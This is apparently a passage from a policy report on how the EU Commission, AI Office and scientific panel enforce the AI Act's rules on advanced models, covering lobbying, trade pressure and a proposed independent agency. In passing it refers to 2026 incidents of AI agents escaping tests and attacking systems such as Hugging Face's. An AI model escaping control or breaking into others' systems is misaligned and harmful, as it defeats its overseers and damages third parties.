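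Even if the Commission is right about the Act's scope, its best-known powers are poorly suited to these incidents. Withdrawing a model from the market does not stop its developer from testing it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggested that the Commission clarify which safeguards it could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. He also suggested checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept the commitments they made when they signed the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. A company that has accepted those commitments would find it awkward to argue that its tests should be free from outside scrutiny, though a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope.

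A court may eventually have to decide. So far there is little to litigate, because the companies have answered the Commission's requests, at least those sent in August. The Commission can send a simple request for information or adopt a formal decision requiring an answer, and Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission has not disclosed which it used with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under EU competition law, which makes the same distinction, a company may decline a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for ignoring a formal decision, and the company can challenge that decision in court. If the AI Act works the same way, a formal decision about an unreleased model would be the most likely to lead to a judgment.

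The dispute is mildly reassuring about independence. The Commission could have used Article 2(8) as a respectable excuse to stay out of the matter, but it publicly rejected that argument. It did so in a press briefing, however, and would take a real legal risk only if it relied on its broad reading of the law in a decision against one of the companies.

### Why there has been no alert

As far as is publicly known, the panel had not issued a qualified alert by 25 November 2026, and the Commission mentions none in its accounts of the panel's meetings. There may still have been one, because the Office can receive and close an alert without it becoming public. But the Commission publicized the panel's contribution to its requests, and it would have had at least as much reason to publicize an alert that led to them.

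The panel may have decided that an alert would serve no purpose, since the Office already knew about the danger and was sending requests for information. The models were presumably among the most advanced, so there was little need to argue that they belonged in the systemic-risk class. The Commission put the questions members contributed to the companies, so members didn't have to find 20 votes for a request of their own. An expert who mainly wanted answers might well have preferred this to drafting an alert.

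This explanation fits November better than September. Before 6 November, the Commission had asked about security in general but, on the public evidence, had not used its powers to demand an account of the incidents, so panel members could reasonably have thought it was doing too little. An alert in September that named a model and described the harm would have made the Office decide within two weeks whether to go further.

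A less flattering possibility is that the panel has been drawn into work whose agenda the Office sets. The Commissioner attended the special meeting and spoke about what her staff had already done. Members then supplied questions for the Office's letters. When the panel met in person for the first time, on 23 November, the Office presented its priorities first, and any topics that members suggested were "for discussion with the AI Office". Members are also paid only for work that the Office has requested, which encourages them to follow its agenda. People who work closely with officials on a shared problem may become reluctant to send them a formal warning, even if nobody suppresses a finding. This is close to what Rovner calls excessive harmony.

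The topics count against this second reading, because a Commission that wanted a docile panel would be unlikely to have asked it to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability was on the agenda of the 9 October meeting and in the questions of 6 November, which suggests that the meeting had some effect on the requests. This is weak evidence of the panel's own influence, though, because the Commission may have proposed the topic.

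The panel may also not have been ready. The Commission had appointed its members about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They have other jobs, and in late November they were still discussing the scope of their "initial work" on loss of control and other risks, including cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. It would have been difficult to write an alert that 31 people would support, probably without access to the companies' records. This explanation doesn't assume that the panel was satisfied with the Commission or dependent on it, but it will become less plausible as the panel holds more meetings.

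The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the questions that members proposed with those the Office sent. If the Office dropped the awkward ones, or had written most of the letter before consulting the panel, its claim that members shaped the requests would look weak. The Office could publish both lists without revealing confidential company information, unless a question drew on the companies' documents. It would also help to know whether any member had proposed an alert. Members who decided against one because they were satisfied with the Commission's actions were using their independence. It would be more worrying if an official had asked them to wait.

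Outsiders may not see any of this, but they will be able to see what the panel publishes over the next year and whether it takes up topics that the Office did not propose. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic could be a better test. If the Office accepts replies that panel members think are inadequate, an alert is the obvious way for the panel to object. The Commission has not said whether members will see the replies, and without them they could hardly judge whether the companies had answered their questions.

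### Checking what the companies report

Virkkunen also admitted in Lisbon that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This matters for future incidents because a request for information can only obtain what a company already knows or can find in its records. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that does no such review could truthfully report that it has found no cases.

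The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three non-profit organisations that work on AI policy or safety, raised a similar problem in November in an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, also signed, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with every stronger measure it has, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should therefore build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on the computing power used in training and the results of safety tests.

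The call to use every measure is premature if it means punishing companies before anyone has read their answers, but it is hard to dispute that the Commission should do more than send letters. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, made the same point in September, when he called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act. These organisations generally favour strict rules on advanced AI, so they could be expected to support enforcement.

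The argument about verification is stronger, and does not depend on how dangerous one thinks the models are. The Office can't easily check a provider's figure for training compute from outside, even though the extra duties can depend on it. It also can't always get access to the model. AFP reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the problem could recur. When the Office can't test a model, it has to rely on the developer's account, even if the Office's own engineers are independent.

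The signatories addressed national leaders, which is odd because the Treaty forbids the Commission to take instructions from governments about enforcement. National leaders can legitimately help in other ways. They can negotiate with other countries, and they have a large say in the EU's long-term budget, which affects how many engineers the Office can hire. The signatories also ask them to support Canada's proposed international "Technology Stability Board" for AI.

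On 1 December, several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary proposed, among other things, placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models. An evaluator with access to test records could spot an escape that the company had missed, and the Office would not have to wait for press reports, but the evaluator would need someone other than the company to report to.

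## Whether simplification and competitiveness policy bends the findings

Since 2025 the Commission has promised businesses lighter digital rules, while its AI Office judges whether the most advanced models are dangerous. Anyone who suspects that the promise is bending those judgements has to establish four premises:

1. The Commission committed itself to lighter digital rules.
2. That commitment reaches the work of the AI Office and the scientific panel.
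3. The Commission's leaders have means to influence that work.
4. Findings or enforcement changed as a result.

There is plenty of evidence that the Commission is committed to simplification and competitiveness, and a fair amount that it has the means to influence findings. It is less clear that this commitment extends to the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and no public source shows that it has changed a finding.

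### The promise of lighter rules

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He partly blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in technology, counting around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. One of his examples was the AI Act's compute threshold, which some state-of-the-art models already exceeded. So the rules on systemic risk were among the competitiveness agenda's targets from the beginning.

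In January 2025 the Commission turned much of Draghi's report into a programme, the Competitiveness Compass. It promised to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. About two weeks later it said it would withdraw its proposed AI liability rules because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, called for a pause in applying the AI Act. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause for both GPAI models and high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring. Regnier, speaking for the Commission, ruled out any pause the next day, and the duties on new GPAI models began on schedule in August.

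For high-risk systems, the refusal lasted only a few months. In September, Draghi called for a pause in those rules, and the Commission proposed one on 19 November as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, which represents the Member States' governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The law was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

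The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies. This is a good reason to postpone a deadline, but it doesn't explain changes that had little to do with standards, such as weakening companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

*Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, objected to several of these changes. It argued that "simplification should not lead to deregulation" and that the Commission's proposal did so. BEUC wanted to keep the duty to register certain AI systems in a public database and the duty on AI literacy. The final law keeps the registration duty but requires less information. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though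 they need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to make literacy a task for governments and itself. On these two points, its proposal was less demanding than the law that the Parliament and the governments adopted.

### What the Omnibus did to the Office and the panel

The general commitment to lighter rules matters more here because the Commission did not exclude GPAI models from it. But the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as adopted, leaves most of the relevant articles unchanged.

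| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months |
| Systemic-risk class and designation (Articles 51 and 52) | No change |
| Duties of GPAI providers (Articles 53 to 55) | No change |
| Scientific panel (Article 68) and qualified alerts (Article 90) | No change |
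| Investigation of GPAI models (Articles 91 to 93) and fines (Article 101) | No change |
| Codes of practice for GPAI models (Article 56) | The Commission judges their adequacy, taking account of the Board's opinion |
| Panel's help to national authorities (Article 69) | Any fee a government pays matches the Commission's rate |
| AI Office's resources (Article 64) | New requirement that they be adequate |
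| AI systems from model makers and on large platforms (Article 75) | The Office supervises them alone, with exceptions |

The companies that had asked for a two-year pause got a shorter one for high-risk systems and none for GPAI models. The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, as planned. If the Commission's leaders had wanted to protect AI developers from the Office, they could have used the Omnibus, since they were already asking the legislators to reopen the Act.

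The change to Article 56 is small, but it directly affects the rules on GPAI models. The Commission and the AI Board previously had to assess together whether a code of practice covered the providers' duties, whereas now the Commission makes the assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Omnibus also removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU by an implementing act, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect, and that procedure seems to have been unnecessary. The change to the assessment matters more, because most of the large providers rely on the Code to show that they comply, and a future Commission that preferred a looser one would no longer need the Board to agree that it was adequate.

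The Omnibus also keeps a simpler way to relax the rules. The Commission can still change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Raising the threshold would address Draghi's complaint without another Omnibus. As a safeguard, the Parliament and the Council could both ask what the panel thought.

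In other respects, simplification gave the AI Office more power. The Office already had a role in supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. It alone now supervises these systems, including when one company built the model and another in the same undertaking built the system. The exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and systems that banks, police and border authorities provide for certain sensitive uses. When the Office inspects a company over a system it supervises, it can enter the premises, copy records and seal offices. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

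The Office's use of these powers is more public than its work on GPAI models. If the Office investigates an AI system and finds no grounds to declare non-compliance, Article 75c requires it to close the case by a decision, and Article 75d requires it to publish that decision. A journalist should therefore be able to read that the Office investigated a company's chatbot and cleared it, but may never learn that the panel sent an alert about the model inside the chatbot and that the Office closed the alert.

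The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists a new ban, which applies from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission would presumably have resisted this ban if it treated every new restriction as an obstacle to competitiveness.

The wider powers may still weaken the Office's work on models by adding to its workload. A Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's files estimates that national authorities would need the equivalent of 117 full-time staff between them to do the supervision that the Omnibus centralises. One office should need fewer because it can avoid much of the duplication between 27 countries, but only about 40 extra staff are planned. If they are too few, managers will have to choose between inspecting chatbots and testing models. Simplification could then lead to fewer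 findings about systemic risk, even though the articles on it haven't changed.

### Governments against a more powerful Office

Centralisation was one of the most disputed parts of the proposal. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January, in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*, that Italy, Germany and several other countries thought it would undermine their national regulators. These countries wanted to limit the Commission's new powers, define responsibilities more clearly, and exclude sensitive areas.

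The Commission argued that companies were building more and more systems on GPAI models, and that supervising these systems takes technical expertise the Office already has, according to slides in the Council of the EU's files. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. An authority that understands a model is well placed to understand a chatbot built on it, and 27 national authorities would struggle to hire a team of model testers each.

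In the governments' written comments from February (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026), Austria stated its "strong opposition" to letting the Office displace national supervisors. Ireland advised against giving the Commission a larger role until there had been time to judge how well a similar division of powers was working under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It also said the plan would weaken the principle that a company's home country supervises it. Ireland had an interest in that principle because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

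Other complaints were about drafting. Italy and Czechia worried that the term "undertaking" was too vague to mark the boundary between the Office and national authorities, and Italy suggested "group" instead. Germany asked whether the Act needed to set out the Office's powers in such detail. The Netherlands wanted national authorities to keep their competence over systems used in policing, migration and justice, among other areas. Sweden supported several of the amendments but wanted its authorities to be able to refuse the Office's requests for help if they would take too many staff.

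In the comments on these articles, only Spain raised the Commission's independence. The Office was to supervise certain high-risk systems after release, while the Commission was to organise the tests they had to pass beforehand. Spain feared that an authority that had approved a system would be less willing to find fault with it later. The draft said the Commission "may" entrust the tests to outside bodies, and the final law says it "shall". Commission officials will therefore not do the testing themselves, but the Commission is still not fully independent of the result, because the outside bodies act on its behalf.

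Governments also won some of the other arguments. The final law has exceptions for certain uses in law enforcement, border management, finance and the administration of justice. It also requires the Office to promptly pass reports of serious incidents to the national authority concerned. But it still does not define "undertaking", so the issue Italy complained about may come up again in court.

The governments also removed a power the Commission had proposed for itself, to start the high-risk rules before the final deadline if it decided that the necessary standards and guidance were ready. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reported that several governments had reservations about this power because it would create legal uncertainty. In their comments, Denmark and Ireland asked for fixed dates, and the final law has them. Whatever the governments' motives, the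 Commission can't use a decision about standards to start or delay these rules for political reasons.

Most of these objections are about who supervises, not about distortion by the Commission. They still matter for independence, because centralisation moves supervision of these systems from national authorities, which are legally required to act independently, to the Office, which has no such duty.

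### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

Lobbying is more visible in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice than in any other part of the Office's work. The Commission chose thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs, and they drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, among them model providers, other companies, academics, authors' groups and civil society organisations.

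The providers had privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. There was a practical reason for this, since the providers would have to follow the Code and knew most about how they tested their models. But they also had bargaining power, because a voluntary code that none of the big developers signed would have been a failure for the Commission. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had already called the requirements unworkable in February.

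The clearest change between drafts concerned discrimination. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory with a powerful model had to assess, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Virkkunen that the draft narrowed a law they had already agreed. The final Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

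The change suited the providers, but it also has a plausible legal explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination arguably falls outside the definition. The chairs presented the third draft as a more streamlined text that took account of comments on the second, and did not attribute its contents to instructions from the Commission. This is consistent with an honest judgement about the Act's definition, but also with the chairs having sensed how much regulation the Commission and the providers would accept. Rovner's indirect politicisation would produce much the same evidence.

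The providers did not get everything they wanted. Signatories must still let independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models in many cases, although the Code allows exceptions. Loss of control, which led to real incidents in 2026, stayed on the compulsory list of risks. Meta refused to sign the final version, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral, which had asked for a pause a week before the Code came out, signed all of it.

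The Commission also published the Code late, on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties on new models began. The Act required it to be ready by 2 May. The delay gave providers an argument for more time, and the Commission then promised signatories their year of leniency. Drafting a technical document with 1,000 participants would be slow even without political pressure, so the delay alone is poor evidence of interference.

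The Code influences the Office's agenda because it affects which dangers companies look for and report, but it is not a finding about any model. If someone did weaken it for the sake of competitiveness, they made some problems harder to discover but did not hide any the Office had already found.

### Trade threats from Washington

The American government also lobbied against the Code. Bloomberg reported that in April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft. The letter seems to have had limited effect, because the final version contained the main elements that developers had criticised. Smaller concessions are hard to rule out without the intermediate drafts.

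Pressure on the EU's other digital laws has been stronger. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that the US openly demanded concessions on digital regulation in exchange for lower tariffs on European steel. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for competition, called this blackmail. French President Emmanuel Macron accused the Commission of being reluctant to take on the large American technology companies.

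The Commission has given way to such threats before. According to Bruegel, it suspended work on an EU-wide digital levy in July 2021 after American pressure. In 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a proposed certification scheme for cloud services after the US threatened to shut European companies out of American government contracts. These were policy choices, which politicians may legitimately bargain over, rather than changes to the result of an investigation.

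In early September 2025, MLex and Reuters reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google over its advertising technology because Maroš Šefčovič, the trade Commissioner, objected. The EU was then waiting for the US to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The case was under competition law, and the delay apparently did not change the conclusion. But it shows that a trade dispute can delay an enforcement decision after the investigators have finished their work, and a decision about an American AI model would go through much the same internal consultation.

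The US position may soften. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The Commission hopes this will make an international agreement on AI easier, and von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss one. But Trump remains President, and much of the pressure on the Commission has come from his administration.

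### Appointments, staff and follow-up

There is less evidence of influence elsewhere, such as on the panel's membership or its late start. The Commission chose the members and chair, but nobody has produced an example of it rejecting an expert for being too worried about AI. The panel includes model testers and risk researchers, and a Commission looking for experts who would support light regulation could easily have found more willing ones. The panel's late start has plausible administrative explanations.

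The Commission has been adding posts, and there is no public record of its leaders refusing a request for more engineers on competitiveness grounds. Such a refusal would be the best evidence that the Office's staff shortage has a political cause.

Publication and follow-up are harder to assess. The Commission appears not to have published an evaluation of any individual GPAI model, so outsiders cannot compare its evaluations with its decisions. The lack of any public finding on OpenAI's unreported escape in May could reflect leniency or the ordinary pace of such work.

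### Whether any finding changed

No public source shows that anyone has altered or suppressed a finding by the AI Office or the scientific panel. No leaked draft reveals a deletion, and no engineer or panel member has publicly described being ordered to drop a conclusion. Nor does any document show the Commission closing a case about a GPAI model to help a European company or please the American government.

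Rovner's signs of politicisation are mostly absent too. The closest match is the Commission's two different accounts of whether the Act covers a model in testing. The question is difficult, and two officials who had not consulted each other could easily give different answers. It would look suspicious if the narrower reading had replaced the broader one after the companies complained.

The lack of evidence that policy has influenced the Office's findings is less informative than it would be for an older regulator. In a March 2026 paper, Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had incorrectly enforced the AI Act, the DSA or the Digital Markets Act. But the Commission could not yet enforce the duties on GPAI models, and there had been only three infringement decisions under the other two laws. By December 2026 the Office had been able to use its full powers for four months, which is too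 short to expect a finished case.

Bruegel points out that a failure to act is also difficult to prove, because it leaves nothing to inspect. To show that the Commission should have opened an investigation, a critic would need information that usually only the company and the Commission have. Suppose the Office receives a worrying test result about a model but assigns its limited staff to a stronger case. The decision could be sensible planning or a favour to the model's developer, and the file might contain the same reasons in both cases.

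Researchers have found signs of such bias elsewhere by comparing many cases. Bruegel cites Lambert, who found in 2019 that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Another study in Bruegel's survey found that competition authorities were less likely to challenge a merger if the buyer had lobbied beforehand. These correlations don't prove that lobbying caused the leniency, but they can reveal a pattern that no single case would show. The method needs many regulated companies, and only about ten developers of the most advanced models received the Commission's security questions in August 2026. Nearly all of them lobby, so there are hardly any non-lobbying developers to compare them with.

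Suspicion is nevertheless widespread. Respondents to the Commission's review of the Digital Markets Act asked the Commission to keep wider political considerations out of enforcement. In November 2025, the Socialists and Democrats, the second-largest group in the European Parliament, reportedly wanted a committee of inquiry into whether the Commission was failing to enforce the Digital Services Act. These complaints concern other laws and sometimes come from political opponents, so they are better evidence that people distrust the Commission than that its policy goals distort findings.

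Some evidence from 2026 goes against the theory that concern for competitiveness has made the Commission timid. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice about safety, and von der Leyen publicly called for slower development of the most advanced models. According to Uuk, the Office presented an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum in November, where both companies and civil society organisations could hear it. Two days later, the AI Board received a similar overview at a meeting where Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, explained how he wanted more companies to use AI. Officials who promote AI and officials who track its dangers evidently still speak at the same meetings, although the published summaries do not show how frank either group was.

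This evidence weighs heavily against the claim that the Commission wants to avoid the subject of dangerous AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether the Commission would take a difficult decision, since sending questions and giving presentations is easy. It also comes from a year when models broke into other organisations' systems and voters noticed, so even a regulator with strong political reasons for leniency might have acted the same way until public attention faded.

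Almost all the pressure discussed so far is towards leniency, but competitiveness policy can also encourage stricter enforcement against foreign companies. The EU wants to depend less on foreign technology, and Bruegel warns that the Commission may be tempted to use enforcement against these companies in the mistaken belief that this would help. "Systemic risk" is still vague in practice, which would make such a bias easier to hide. For example, an official could describe the same weakness as a serious danger in an American model and as an early technical problem in a European one.

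That would still be politicisation, even if each decision against an American company had some technical support. People who favour strict rules would find it hard to notice, because they would like the results. If Washington pressed the Commission to be lenient with American companies and European industry pressed it for protection, the Commission might end up treating American companies about as harshly as it should, but for bad reasons. The two pressures would offset each other less for European developers, because neither gives the Commission a reason to be strict with them.

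The best way to check whether competitiveness policy bends the Office's findings is to compare how it treats companies with similar problems. If Mistral and an American developer both failed to report an incident of similar severity, the Office should ask them similar questions, give them similar deadlines and propose similar penalties. If the Office published the questions it sends to each company, with trade secrets removed, outsiders could make at least part of that comparison.

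## Whether enforcement should move to an independent agency

Comparing similar cases could show that the Commission favours some companies, but only after it had done so several times. Supporters of an independent agency want to prevent such favouritism by taking the cases away from the Commission. The European Parliament voted for a version of this idea in 2023, while the AI Act was still being negotiated.

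### The office that the Parliament wanted

The Commission's original proposal for the Act left most enforcement to national authorities, with a board to coordinate them. In November 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the Parliament's lead negotiators, circulated a plan to replace the board with an AI Office. According to PYMNTS, a trade news site, the Office would have been almost a new EU agency, with its own legal personality, funding and staff. If national authorities disagreed about who should handle a case, the Office would have issued a binding decision within three months.

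The plan met early resistance. Conservative members of the Parliament had already opposed an AI agency because of its cost, and Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* mentions opposition from governments too. Bertuzzi reported that by late February 2023 the negotiators had "downsized" the Office's role. *The case for an EU AI Agency*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, argued for an agency that could help such companies find funding as well as enforce the Act. That agency would have combined promotion with enforcement, as today's Office does.

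The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The adopted text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes the Office as "an independent body of the Union". Its executive director could not take instructions from any government or other body. A management board would appoint the director and adopt the budget. Each country's AI authority would have one vote on the board, while the Commission would have a seat but no vote.

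But this Office could not have fined anyone. It would have advised, coordinated joint investigations, mediated between national authorities and monitored "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls GPAI models. It would also have issued an annual report on these models and their risks. Enforcement would have stayed with the Member States, each with a single supervisory authority. The final Act instead created an Office with strong powers over GPAI models but no legal independence.

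The negotiators worked behind closed doors, so outsiders can only infer why the independent version failed. Money was probably one reason. In early 2024, the Commission told governments that the EU's 2021–2027 budget did not provide for additional funding, according to *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024). An agency would have needed its own administration as well as engineers. A Commission department could also start work much sooner.

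The Commission also wanted the job. *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules* (Greenacre, 2024) reports that the Commission offered to house the Office so that its staff could work with the teams enforcing the Commission's other digital laws. Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CNECT, defended combining oversight and promotion as a way "to always look at the two sides of the coin".

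At least one government saw an advantage in the Office's weaker status. France's finance ministry said in February 2024 that because the Office was "a service and not an agency", France intended to be "very closely involved in its work", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement*. The ministry may only have meant helping with policy, since the Treaty would not have allowed France to steer enforcement.

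### What research says about independent regulators

Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) revived the idea, arguing that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. It called for a single authority to take over enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the DSA and the AI Act. Bruegel's longer policy brief of March 2026 is more cautious. It found no evidence yet that the Commission had enforced these laws incorrectly, so it bases its case for change on the risk that political pressure will distort enforcement.

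The brief reviews several studies of whether independence improves a regulator's work. Koop and Hanretty compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries in 2018. Authorities with more formal independence ranked significantly higher for the perceived quality of their work, and larger authorities also ranked higher. A 2022 survey by Koop and Jordana found that studies of utility and financial services regulators reported either a significant benefit from independence or no significant effect.

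Ma's 2010 study found that independence in practice improved the enforcement of antitrust and merger law, but legal independence had no such effect when governments kept some political control over the authority. Guidi confirmed this in 2015. These results are compatible with Koop and Hanretty's if legal protection usually, but not always, gives a regulator some real freedom.

This evidence supports independence, but it is weaker than it first appears. Perceived quality partly reflects reputation, and lawyers who believe in independent regulators may rate them more highly. Countries that leave their regulators alone may also pay them better and have stronger courts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of independence. None of these studies covers AI regulators, whose testing methods are new and who have almost no past cases to draw on.

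The finding about formal independence most clearly implies that an EU AI agency would achieve little if the Commission still chose its leaders, decided whether to renew their terms and controlled its budget. Koop and Hanretty's result on size is a reason not to split a small team of specialists between two bodies.

### A trade threat in numbers

The brief also uses a simple game-theory model to argue that an agency would protect the EU from American trade threats. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. The brief states the payoffs in letters, but numbers are easier to follow.

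Suppose that enforcement raises the EU's payoff by 3 and lowers the US's by 2. A trade war lowers the EU's payoff by 5 and the US's by 4, whether or not the EU enforces its rules. These numbers fit the brief's assumptions that enforcement benefits the EU more than it hurts the US, and that a trade war hurts the EU more than enforcement benefits it. If the EU enforces its rules and the US retaliates with a trade war, the EU ends up with 3 − 5 = −2 and the US with −2 − 4 = −6.

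| | US imposes tariffs | US does not impose tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without a credible threat, the EU enforces, because enforcing gives it a better result whether the US imposes tariffs (−2 instead of −5) or not (3 instead of 0). The US does better without tariffs whatever the EU does, because tariffs always cost it 4. The EU therefore enforces and the US imposes no tariffs, which gives the EU 3 and the US −2. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

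Now suppose the US convinces the Commission that it will impose tariffs whenever the EU enforces, even though the tariffs would hurt American companies and consumers. The Commission then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it does not enforce. The US gets 0 instead of −2 without imposing any tariffs.

An agency that considers only whether a company has broken the law would enforce regardless of the tariff threat. This removes the bottom row of the table, where the EU doesn't enforce. The US would then get −6 with tariffs and −2 without them, so tariffs would leave it 4 points worse off and could not change the agency's decision. If the US accepts this, it drops the threat, and the EU gets its payoff of 3.

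The argument depends on the US not retaliating once an independent agency is in charge of enforcement. But to explain why the Commission gives in, the brief assumes that the US is committed to retaliating even when this is self-defeating. If that commitment survives the creation of the agency, the EU gets −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get by giving in. If p is the probability that the US retaliates anyway, the EU's expected payoff from enforcement is 3 − 5p. With these numbers, the agency is better than a Commission that always gives in only if p is below 60%.

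Bruegel expects the US to stop retaliating eventually because retaliation would gain it nothing. That is plausible over several cases. If the US imposed tariffs after the agency's first decision but gave up before the second, the EU's payoffs would be −2 and then 3, a total of 1, compared with 0 if it gave in both times. The Commission would find it harder to establish a reputation for not giving in because it could change its mind in every case, so the US would have a reason to try again.

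But retaliation doesn't have to be rational in the game's narrow sense. The brief itself says that American tariffs on vehicles from Canada and Mexico caused significant losses for American manufacturers. A US Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 has since limited the President's power to impose such tariffs without Congress. The administration can still retaliate against foreign measures it considers discriminatory, and it could easily describe a fine on an American AI company that way. In its 2025 article, Bruegel conceded that the US might retaliate against an agency's decisions, but argued that it would get nothing in return.

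The UK offers a partial test. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened retaliation after Ofcom, the UK's independent communications regulator, began investigating the social network X. The brief calls such threats empty because the British government cannot control Ofcom's investigations or fines, but Ofcom's independence did not prevent the threat.

The US can also put pressure on individuals. In December 2025, it imposed visa restrictions on the former Commissioner Thierry Breton. The head of an independent agency would have the same reason to worry about travelling to the US or working there later. The game leaves out this kind of pressure because the agency's staff have no interests of their own in it.

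The bottom row does not disappear altogether either, because EU legislators could still change the law. Instead of asking the EU to drop a case, the US government could demand a higher compute threshold or a smaller budget for the agency. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so legislators can amend the AI Act fairly quickly. But such a concession would need the support of other institutions and would be much more visible than a Commissioner quietly shelving a draft decision.

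The game also includes no European developers, so it cannot show whether the Commission would be lenient with Mistral for the sake of industrial policy. An agency whose only task was enforcement could also help prevent such leniency, but its board and budget would have to be independent of the European politicians who want Mistral to succeed.

### Why the brief excludes the AI Act for now

Bruegel recommends an agency for the DSA but thinks one is currently unsuitable for the DMA and the AI Act. The DMA is close to competition law, which the Commission would continue to enforce. Separating their enforcement would make investigations harder to coordinate and increase the risk of punishing a company twice for the same conduct.

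The brief finds the case for a DSA agency strongest because the DSA attracts the most political pressure, particularly over freedom of speech. In July 2025, for instance, the staff of a US congressional committee called the DSA a foreign censorship threat in a report. The DSA's obligations are also unlikely to change soon, and the Commission keeps clarifying them through guidelines and codes, so an agency would have relatively settled rules to apply.

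The rules on AI are less settled. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain the provisions on GPAI models, which legislators added in a hurry after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By November 2025 the Commission had proposed amending the Act, before all of it applied. The AI Office's experts help prepare such proposals, and Bruegel fears the proposals would get worse if those experts left. An agency's staff might also have less say in new legislation than officials inside the Commission, as outside bodies often do. The brief accepts that an AI agency may become desirable once the law is more stable.

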